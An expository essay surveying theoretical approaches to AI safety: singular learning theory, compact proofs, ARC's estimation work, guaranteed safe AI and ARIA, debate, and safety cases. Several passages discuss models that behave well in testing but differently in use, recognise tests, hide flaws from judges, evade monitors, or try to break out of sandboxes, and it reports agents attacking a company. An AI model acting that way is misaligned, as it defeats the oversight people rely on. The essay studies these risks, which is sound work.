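
The group with the lowest free energy gets the most belief, and lowering it by 1 multiplies the group's share by about 2.7.

The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how precise the weights have to be. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². After n examples, a setting is good enough if its loss is below about 1/n, so w has to be within 1/√n of zero. This is 0.01 for 10,000 examples and 0.001 for a million. The fraction of settings that are good enough shrinks like n^(−1/2), and λ is the 1/2 in that exponent. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w only has to be within 0.1 of zero for 10,000 examples, and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

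Weights can also compensate for each other. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of two weights with a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Classical statistics would give 1 because it assumes that the data determine every weight, which makes λ half the number of weights. A neural network's weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss, so its λ can be far below half the number of weights.

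If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ is favored, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a preference for simpler solutions. A simple solution can also be favored when its loss is slightly worse. For example, a shortcut with a loss of 0.52 and a λ of 5 can be favored over the full solution with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of shortcut | Free energy of full solution | Favoured |
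|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 555 | 845 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 5,246 | 5,461 | Shortcut |
| 22,550 | 11,776 | 11,776 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 52,058 | 50,576 | Full solution |

The switch is very sharp. The odds favour the shortcut by more than 10^19 to 1 at 20,000 examples and the full solution by more than 10^19 to 1 at 25,000.

This matters for safety if the shortcut is something like "do whatever gets a high score" and the full solution is "do what people want". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to training by reward, and warns that any finite amount of training may favour a simpler, less aligned policy. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, which only indirectly changes the structure inside the network. If singular learning theory worked well enough, developers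 could predict what kind of data, and how much of it, would make training favour the solution they want.

### Measuring λ in real networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still working on upper limits for networks with three layers. Researchers instead estimate λ by shaking the trained weights. They run gradient descent with random noise added at each step, and with a pull back towards the starting point so that the weights don't wander off. Then they record how much the loss rises on average. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the formula:

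estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the shaken network − loss of the trained network)

Here β controls how strongly the process favours a low loss. If nβ is 10,000 and the loss rises by 0.03 on average, the estimate is 300, the same as for 600 weights that the data fully determine.

The largest networks in this research have several billion parameters. Ji and colleagues cite work on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used the same kind of sampling on a 9-billion-parameter reward model made from Google's Gemma 2, as part of a method for reducing the model's biases.

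Ji and colleagues doubt that the standard estimates mean much at this scale. With the usual settings, the noise moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the trained solution. When they strengthened the pull enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only their starting assumptions. They therefore confined the noise to the region where predictions stay the same. They then tested the theory on how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets.

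First they switched parts of the network off or altered their outputs to find out which ones did the work. Then they measured how sensitive the loss was to each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. When a component's sensitivity changed, its importance for the task tended to change too, with a correlation of 0.51. Much of this came from a trend that the whole model shared, so the measurement is less useful for locating a new ability than the correlation suggests. (Pythia-1B is also not very good at brackets, and gets only about 60% right.)

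A more basic problem is that gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights and never compares all of them, as a Bayesian learner does. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the neighbourhood of the current weights as a small Bayesian model. A comment on *Announcing Timaeus*, the launch post of an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, proposes that if training jumps from one solution to another with a higher λ, a Bayesian learner should make the same switch at some point as the amount of data grows. But *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* lists the exact relationship between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as an important open problem.

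Watanabe's formula is also only guaranteed for unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that a real network has so many weights that the formula's error could be enormous with realistic amounts of data. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². With unlimited data the second term dominates, so λ is 1/2. But until there are about 100 million examples, the first term matters more, and the network behaves as if λ were 1/4. Anyone using the limiting value to predict when a shortcut will lose could be badly wrong.

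### Compact proofs

Even a correct theory of what training favours wouldn't guarantee how any one network behaves. You can get a guarantee by brute force if there are few enough possible inputs. Suppose a network has to name the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is.

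Jason Gross and colleagues showed how to do better in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained on this kind of task. They had one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Suppose someone studies such a network and finds that it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Attention gives each number a share in proportion to e^score. If every number scores at least 5 points more than the number below it, the worst possible list contains the largest number once and the next-largest three times. The largest number's share is then

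1 ÷ (1 + 3 × e^(−5)) = 98%

Checking the 63 gaps between neighbouring scores proves this for all 16.8 million lists at once. A few thousand more comparisons can show whether a 98% share is always enough to produce the right answer. The proof is short because its writer understood what the network does.

It also offers a way to test that understanding. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a program called a verifier takes the explanation and the network's weights and calculates the lowest accuracy consistent with both. A wrong or vague explanation gives a weak bound on accuracy or needs a long proof. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether people find the explanation convincing.

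The method has difficulty because trained weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers. Suppose 100 of these can each shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically around 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output in the same direction, for a total of 1.0. Gross and colleagues identified these accumulating errors as a key obstacle and suggested that future work might guarantee only the typical case.

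Researchers have since extended the proofs to a few more kinds of network. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) worked with a one-layer transformer that included the feed-forward and normalisation layers missing from the earlier experiments. Their program can prove that a given text "overwhelms" the model, meaning that the output will be the same whatever short text comes next. A guarantee about a specific failure like this may be closer to what safety researchers need than a guarantee about accuracy.

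Until recently, someone had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the model's activity at many layers as a combination of separate features. In the main tests, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

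The errors grow too fast from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ (largest factor by which the layer can stretch an error) × (error before it) + (new error)

If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 10.2, about a thousand times the error from one layer. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same artificial neuron at once. After being trained to keep these features apart, the crosscoder preserved about 60% of the layer's performance with only the strongest feature at each neuron, up from 10%.

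According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proofs and formal verification of this kind still work only on small models. They are also hard to use for safety because a compact proof needs a precise score and a precise description of the inputs. Both are easy to give for a task like "name the largest number" but very hard to give for "don't deceive the user".

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

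Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, now look for heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These are arguments about what a network probably does. The researchers assume that things are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, then revise their estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a model that causes a catastrophe only if its output meets three conditions. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance of being met and the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. You would need about 10^18 random tests to measure that directly, but only about 3 million to measure the three chances separately and multiply them. If someone then points out that the second and third conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in 10^12.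 A proof would have had to rule out such connections from the start.

Testing is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in 10 million. A developer who tests a million inputs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a model used a billion times a day would fail about 100 times a day. ARC is especially worried about models that behave well during training and plan to behave differently later, since testing might never trigger the bad behaviour. An estimate of the failure rate based on the weights could account for this behaviour even if no one had seen it.

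To distinguish its estimates from ordinary testing, ARC requires them to be "mechanistic", meaning that they must follow from the network's structure. Suppose an estimator starts with an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A tester would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. ARC's estimator may revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs until the network's structure gives a reason to expect similar outputs on the others.

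Despite this apparent handicap, ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with the right explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the "matching sampling principle". The explanation could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible to people, because only a program has to use it. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

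In 2025 ARC reported progress on several mathematical problems with random inputs, and partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights were trained. Its main published result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain feed-forward network without attention.

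A single neuron can illustrate the method. It multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.995, which we can calculate without running the neuron on any input. Estimating that average by testing, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 85,000 random inputs.

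Later layers are harder because their inputs depend on one another and no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues track averages, correlations between pairs of neurons, and relationships among groups of three or four from one layer to the next. They proved that, for any fixed number of layers, this method beats sampling once the network is wide enough.

The widest networks in the experiments had 256 neurons per layer. With four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the software itself was often slower. The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, the method estimated, with an error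 below 30%, the probability of events about 100 times too rare for that many tests to detect.

All of these networks were untrained and had random weights. Random weights keep a network's internal values close to bell curves, but training can create precise dependencies between many neurons at once, and the method leaves these out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The remaining step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for human language.

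ARC has worked with trained networks before. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that research, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling, but the team then moved to random networks to get the theory right. This was probably sensible, although the theory, while more exact, now describes networks less like the systems it is meant for.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised a problem that better mathematics might not solve. An explanation can't cover everything, so the search for one needs a way to select what to explain. If a model's plan to deceive people has no effect on its training score, the explanation may leave it out. An ARC researcher replied to the critic in 2026 that they had much clearer answers than a year earlier, but admitted that the critic might not find them comforting.

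Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 and estimated its chances in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it is very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Few theoretical programmes in AI safety have been so easy to prove wrong. A method that beats sampling on a fully trained network, even a small one, would be much better evidence for the approach than any further result about random networks.

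### Will deep learning have a scientific theory?

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues made a more general case for optimism in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a theory resembling physics, which they call "learning mechanics", and want it to predict averages, such as how fast the loss falls or how much weights change. Their evidence includes simplified networks that people can solve exactly, regularities such as scaling laws, and signs that networks with different designs learn similar internal representations.

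They also think deep learning is an unusually good subject for science. The rule that updates the weights is public, and anyone with the network can record every weight at every step. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response, notes that physicists usually have to infer the underlying laws from observed motion. Networks are hard to understand because they have so many interacting parts.

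Critics object that theorists mostly study systems unlike the ones that matter. *Position* (2026), an essay on priorities in machine learning research, criticises the use of stylised models and mathematical limits that depart from frontier systems. The difference in size alone is large, as the table shows by comparing the networks above with a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.

| Method | Largest network described above | How many times larger a trillion-parameter model is |
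|---|---|---|
| Sampling around trained weights | 9 billion parameters | 110 |
| Proofs from crosscoders, for single layers | 33 million parameters | 30,000 |
| ARC's estimates from random weights | 330,000 parameters | 3 million |

Simon and colleagues agree that explaining a large language model will take a long time, but reply that a law can hold at every size without explaining the whole model. Engineers already use scaling laws and the rules of maximal update parametrisation to plan large models from small ones. If different networks learn similar things, the cause must be something they share, and researchers can look for it in a small network.

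That is a good reply for properties that change smoothly with size, but it has to be checked for each law. For example, the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a comparison between small models would have underestimated it. A small network may also lack the behaviour that worries people. Even an exact account of a network that names the largest of four numbers will not show how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

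*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that the theory has mainly explained facts people already knew, and reports that engineers who train language models don't find it useful. It makes a partial exception for rules like maximal update parametrisation, but says people could have found those by experiment or with a very simple model. This undervalues theory somewhat, since a good theory should let people derive rules from simple models.

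In the comments, someone argued that the failure of sophisticated theory to explain language models suggests that the missing explanation lies in the data. The reviewer answered that researchers had known since 2016 that networks that generalise can also memorise random labels, so any explanation of why they generalise must involve what they are learning. The reviewer also asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to be more useful. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the networks and the data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also supports having a theory of data, but says its author has yet to find a satisfying one.

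The reviewer's most important objection for safety is that researchers have no hope of using learning mechanics to work out what a particular network has learned, let alone to audit it. Simon and colleagues mostly accept this limit. They compare their subject to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour and goals to psychology. A theory of averages could predict a model's loss very accurately and still miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses.

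In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that AI needs theory, just as steam engines needed a science before people could prevent disasters. But engineers made boilers safer by calculating the stress in their walls, not by using thermodynamics. Learning mechanics might contribute to the equivalent calculation for AI by helping people who examine individual networks. They usually assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Simon and colleagues hope to derive from the data and the training process when such assumptions hold. If they succeed, an auditor would know when a network could contain something that the usual tools can't find.

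## Guarantees that do not require understanding the system

If nobody can read a network well enough to audit it, developers may still be able to limit the harm it does. Jacob Steinhardt and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about one way to do this, statistical guarantees, in the 2013 conversation on MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt said his impression was that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a guarantee within its stated terms. His example was a barrel from which someone draws items at random. If the draws really are independent and come from the same distribution, and the first 1,000 items work, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

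### What a run of clean tests guarantees

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a developer tests it on n inputs chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A higher failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, so after n clean tests:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

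For 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%, three times Yudkowsky's figure. If one item in 500 in the barrel were bad, 1,000 tests would still find no failures 13.5% of the time, so passing them all can't rule out that failure rate. His figure is still reasonable as a best guess. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next item fails after n tests without a failure is 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002 here.

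The calculation works for a network nobody understands, but small bounds require many tests. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If the failure would be a catastrophe, the developer can't run tests in which it could really happen, so the tests have to take place in safer conditions that differ from the real world.

### When use differs from testing

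The bound covers only inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. A system that always fails on one rare kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test inputs, has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If that kind makes up a fifth of the inputs in real use, the system fails one time in five, even though the tests seemed to limit its failure rate to 0.3%.

A developer who knows how far use can depart from testing can correct for it. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in testing, then:

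95% upper bound on the failure rate in use ≈ 3r/n

With 1,000 clean tests and r = 10, the bound is 3%. In the example above, r is 2,000 and the formula gives 600%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. If some kind of input comes up in real use but never in testing, r is infinite. A model's ability to recognise tests is enough to make r infinite, because the model can then treat inputs from real use as a separate kind, which never comes up in testing.

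Yudkowsky called this the problem of context change. He imagined an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can produce them only by making people happy, and its programmers see it succeed 10,000 times. Once it is powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces.

Steinhardt thought such an AI would be "extraordinarily dysfunctional", and Amodei said it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had understood the difference between a smile and happiness all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. Steinhardt also pointed out that the world changes constantly, so a system that can't handle change would break long before it became superintelligent.

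This is a good argument about beliefs, because a system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which it can notice and use to correct those beliefs. But Yudkowsky said that reality doesn't "bite back" against a wrong goal in the same way, and Steinhardt agreed that a system can't learn what to value from facts about the world alone. Experience with changing conditions is therefore much better evidence that a system will stay competent than that it will stay well-behaved.

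Amodei asked whether the complexity of AI was a reason to try harder for formal proofs or to rely on statistics instead. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning, since the outside world is too uncertain for theorems. Luke Muehlhauser added that engineers already verify the core decision-making of some software but "can't formally verify against the universe".

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's plan or program meets the specification in the world model. The AI can be an untrusted black box, because nothing it proposes takes effect without a valid proof.

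A simplified power grid shows how this works. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz. When demand exceeds supply the frequency falls, and a controller has to correct it. Measure how far the frequency is from 50, once a second:

next deviation = deviation − correction + disturbance

This is the world model, with the added assumption that the disturbance never exceeds 0.05 hertz in either direction. The specification is that the deviation must always stay within 0.5 hertz.

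Suppose an AI proposes a controller that removes half of the deviation every second. It would reduce the largest allowed deviation, 0.5, to 0.25, and the disturbance could then raise that to at most 0.30. So a grid that starts within the limits is still within them a second later, and the same argument applies to every later second. This one inequality covers every possible series of disturbances, which no number of tests could do.

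If the AI instead proposes a neural network as the controller, the verifier needs to prove only that the network's correction always leaves a deviation of 0.45 or less. Engineers can skip that proof by putting a monitor on the network's output. Whenever the network's correction would leave more than 0.45, the monitor discards the correction and halves the deviation instead. The frequency then stays within the limits whatever the network does, even if its corrections are designed to crash the grid. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a similar arrangement of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a guarantee that covers all three together.

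A real grid has thousands of interacting variables, and its set of safe states is far more complicated than a range from −0.5 to 0.5. Finding that set by hand may be hopeless. Ammann proposes training another network to find a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. Finding a certificate can take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less computation, so people only have to trust the small program that checks it.

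The guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model. The toy specification doesn't mention customers, so a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a hospital. The world model can also be wrong, for example about how much generation the grid can lose at once. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost more generation at once than its grid operator had reserves to cover. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the overall limit is about 1%.

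### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks. The simplest tools start with a range for each input, such as 0 to 1, and calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer, until they have a range for the output.

The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range computes an output range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and treating each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Halving every range gives 1,024 cases with ten inputs and about 10^30 with 100. Better tools track some of the relationships between neurons' values and choose carefully where to split, but they still face this exponential growth.

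One of the contest's standard problems comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks have 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights each. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, is among the largest networks in recent contests. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger. The contest's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have had fewer than 100,000 weights.

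Stating precisely what to prove is a bigger problem than the size of the network. A typical theorem in the contest is that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter the network's answer. The properties that matter most for safety are much harder to state that precisely, as is also the case with compact proofs. Guaranteed safe AI avoids part of the difficulty by verifying what the AI produces, which can be far smaller and simpler than the AI itself.

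### Programs that come with proofs

Software is the best case for this approach because programming languages define exactly what each instruction does. In a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser imagined an AI with a small verified core surrounded by parts built by whatever method worked. He based this idea on seL4, the central component of an operating system, which researchers had proved correct in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years.

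The US defence agency DARPA later tested verified software, including seL4, on an unmanned helicopter and other vehicles, and the software held up against professional attackers. But verification took 23 lines of proof for every line of code, so few organisations had the resources to do the same. AI has widened the gap between the effort of writing code and the effort of verifying it by making unverified code much easier to produce. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

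Language models can also write the proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with computer-checkable proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. These results are from 2025 models, so they probably understate what models can do now. On an older test, in which models only had to supply proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

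A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, whereas people can accept an explanation that is plausible but wrong. But someone still has to write the specification. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in 2014 that researchers were already fairly good at proving that programs met formal requirements, but that writing requirements to match what people want was much harder. Better AI has made proofs much easier to produce. It can also suggest specifications, but a person has to judge whether they are right.

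### How ARIA changed its plans

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. Dalrymple started it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" that check its proofs.

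ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning part, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have picked no winner, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. The £18 million went instead to the software tools for writing and checking proofs.

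ARIA then dropped its next round of funding for physical systems such as power grids and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, although existing projects could finish. One project's team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI from being openly available. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

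Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall would be useful even if nobody put a gatekeeper around a general AI. But it would protect other systems from AI, whereas the original plan was to restrict the AI itself. A company could still release a dangerous model, and unverified software would remain vulnerable to it.

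The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to know whether the tools will work at the intended scale. Through its 2026 funding call, ARIA paid some teams to build verified security software and others to attack it. If the attackers fail, that will be good evidence for verification in cybersecurity, but little evidence about physical systems.

### The physical world and the definition of harm

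Andrew Dickson made the main case against extending proofs to the physical world in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Nobody has an adequate description for the dangers that worry people most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a model of the human body far beyond present biology, along with accurate data about the people it might reach. It would also require a formal definition of harm to use as the specification, and nobody has one.

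Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is conservative. A bridge engineer designs for any wind up to some limit, without predicting the exact wind. Ammann wants models that can include this kind of uncertainty, in which people know the range of possibilities but not their probabilities.

A model can be so cautious that no controller passes. In the toy grid, this happens if the model allows disturbances of up to 0.6 hertz, because even after a perfect correction, a single disturbance could push the frequency past the 0.5 hertz limit. For a poorly understood system such as the human body, a model cautious enough to be trustworthy might forbid almost everything useful.

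Another reply is to check the model while the system runs. If the grid starts to behave in ways the model doesn't allow, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. This works for problems that develop slowly enough to catch, but not for harm that comes in a single irreversible step, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen.

The objection about harm is easier to answer for specialised systems. A grid controller needs limits on frequency, voltage and disconnections, not a definition of human welfare. But a general AI is valuable because people can ask it for nearly anything, and no short list of limits covers everything it might do. So far, Dickson's argument is strong against guarantees for a general assistant acting freely in the world, but much weaker against guarantees for software or well-understood machines. Even verified software depends partly on the physical world. The seL4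 proof, for example, assumes that the hardware works correctly.

### Debate

When people can't write a specification, they can try to judge an AI's answers directly, but a very capable AI may give answers they can't evaluate. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. The theory treats both systems as black boxes and assumes only that each tries to win.

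Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, the other disagrees, and the judge has no time to add them. The first debater must state the total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to 50,000. If the original claim is false, at least one of the two totals is wrong, and the opponent points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds one number is left, and the judge checks it against the list. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023, and will catch a false claim if the opponent picks a wrong total every round.

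Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in many board games on boards of any size. A judge who checks a written proof from a single adviser can settle only problems in the class NP, which is probably much smaller.

The weakness is that this assumes perfect debaters. In the example, the honest debater can find the wrong half by adding it up. But a dishonest debater might offer an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, without either side knowing which one. An honest opponent picking a step to challenge would then choose the false one only 1% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

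Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one of the smaller claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for the judge. A prover that has hidden a flaw from everyone, including itself, doesn't know which probability to dispute.

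They proved that, under certain conditions, the honest side can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The most important condition is that true claims have stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of them necessary, is not stable. If the probability of each step drops from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion drops from 100% to 37%. An argument from 100 independent pieces of evidence, most of which point the same way, is stable, because small errors hardly affect the balance. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for safety have stable arguments. Ordinary mathematical proofs are often more like the first example, where every step is necessary.

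The theorem also describes what the best strategies achieve without showing that training finds them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four more things a developer would have to show before relying on an AI that does research inside the company. These are that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that some errors in its work are tolerable. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. Staying honest in use is an instance of Yudkowsky's problem of context change, which continued training after release might reduce.

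Experiments have given debate some support. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help from the models. But the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, which they couldn't do in a dispute about a plan's future consequences.

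### What developers rely on now

AI companies don't claim to have a proof that their models are safe. In 2024 Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and proposed working towards safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. An AI safety case could include a proof about one component, test results for another and expert judgement for the rest. Ideally, it would end with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

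On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. This followed a series of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that new abilities at each level make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

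OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says developers should track whether models recognise that they are in a test. Without this tracking, no statistical bound would mean much. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. A colleague should also write a report arguing against each safety case, and each senior reviewer should be able to veto the training run.

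These rules make it harder for a company to ignore a warning, but they can't produce evidence nobody knows how to get. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). He still didn't think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried that listing risks one by one can miss the risk that matters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance, also see significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have developed (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

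By November OpenAI was combining several kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed environments with no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can fix the gaps they find. These tests are good evidence about whether the sandboxes can contain models of roughly the same ability as the attackers, but weaker evidence about the next generation, which may find gaps that current models can't.

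Monitoring has a similar weakness. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on models writing down their reasoning, because a model is easier to catch if it writes that it intends to cheat. In December the company proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the requirements at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models become more capable.

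## Whether AI systems built by trial and error could supply the theory

More capable models may be harder to monitor, but they are also better at mathematics. If they become good enough, people could have them develop a theory of safe AI.

### The argument for waiting

According to MIRI's transcript of the 2013 conversation on its strategy, Holden Karnofsky agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems behind safe AI, but he thought people would have "a much better tool" for it once AI had advanced. He also said that the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", and that attacking the problems with pure theory seemed "kind of weird". Waiting would therefore also give researchers a real system on which to test their ideas.

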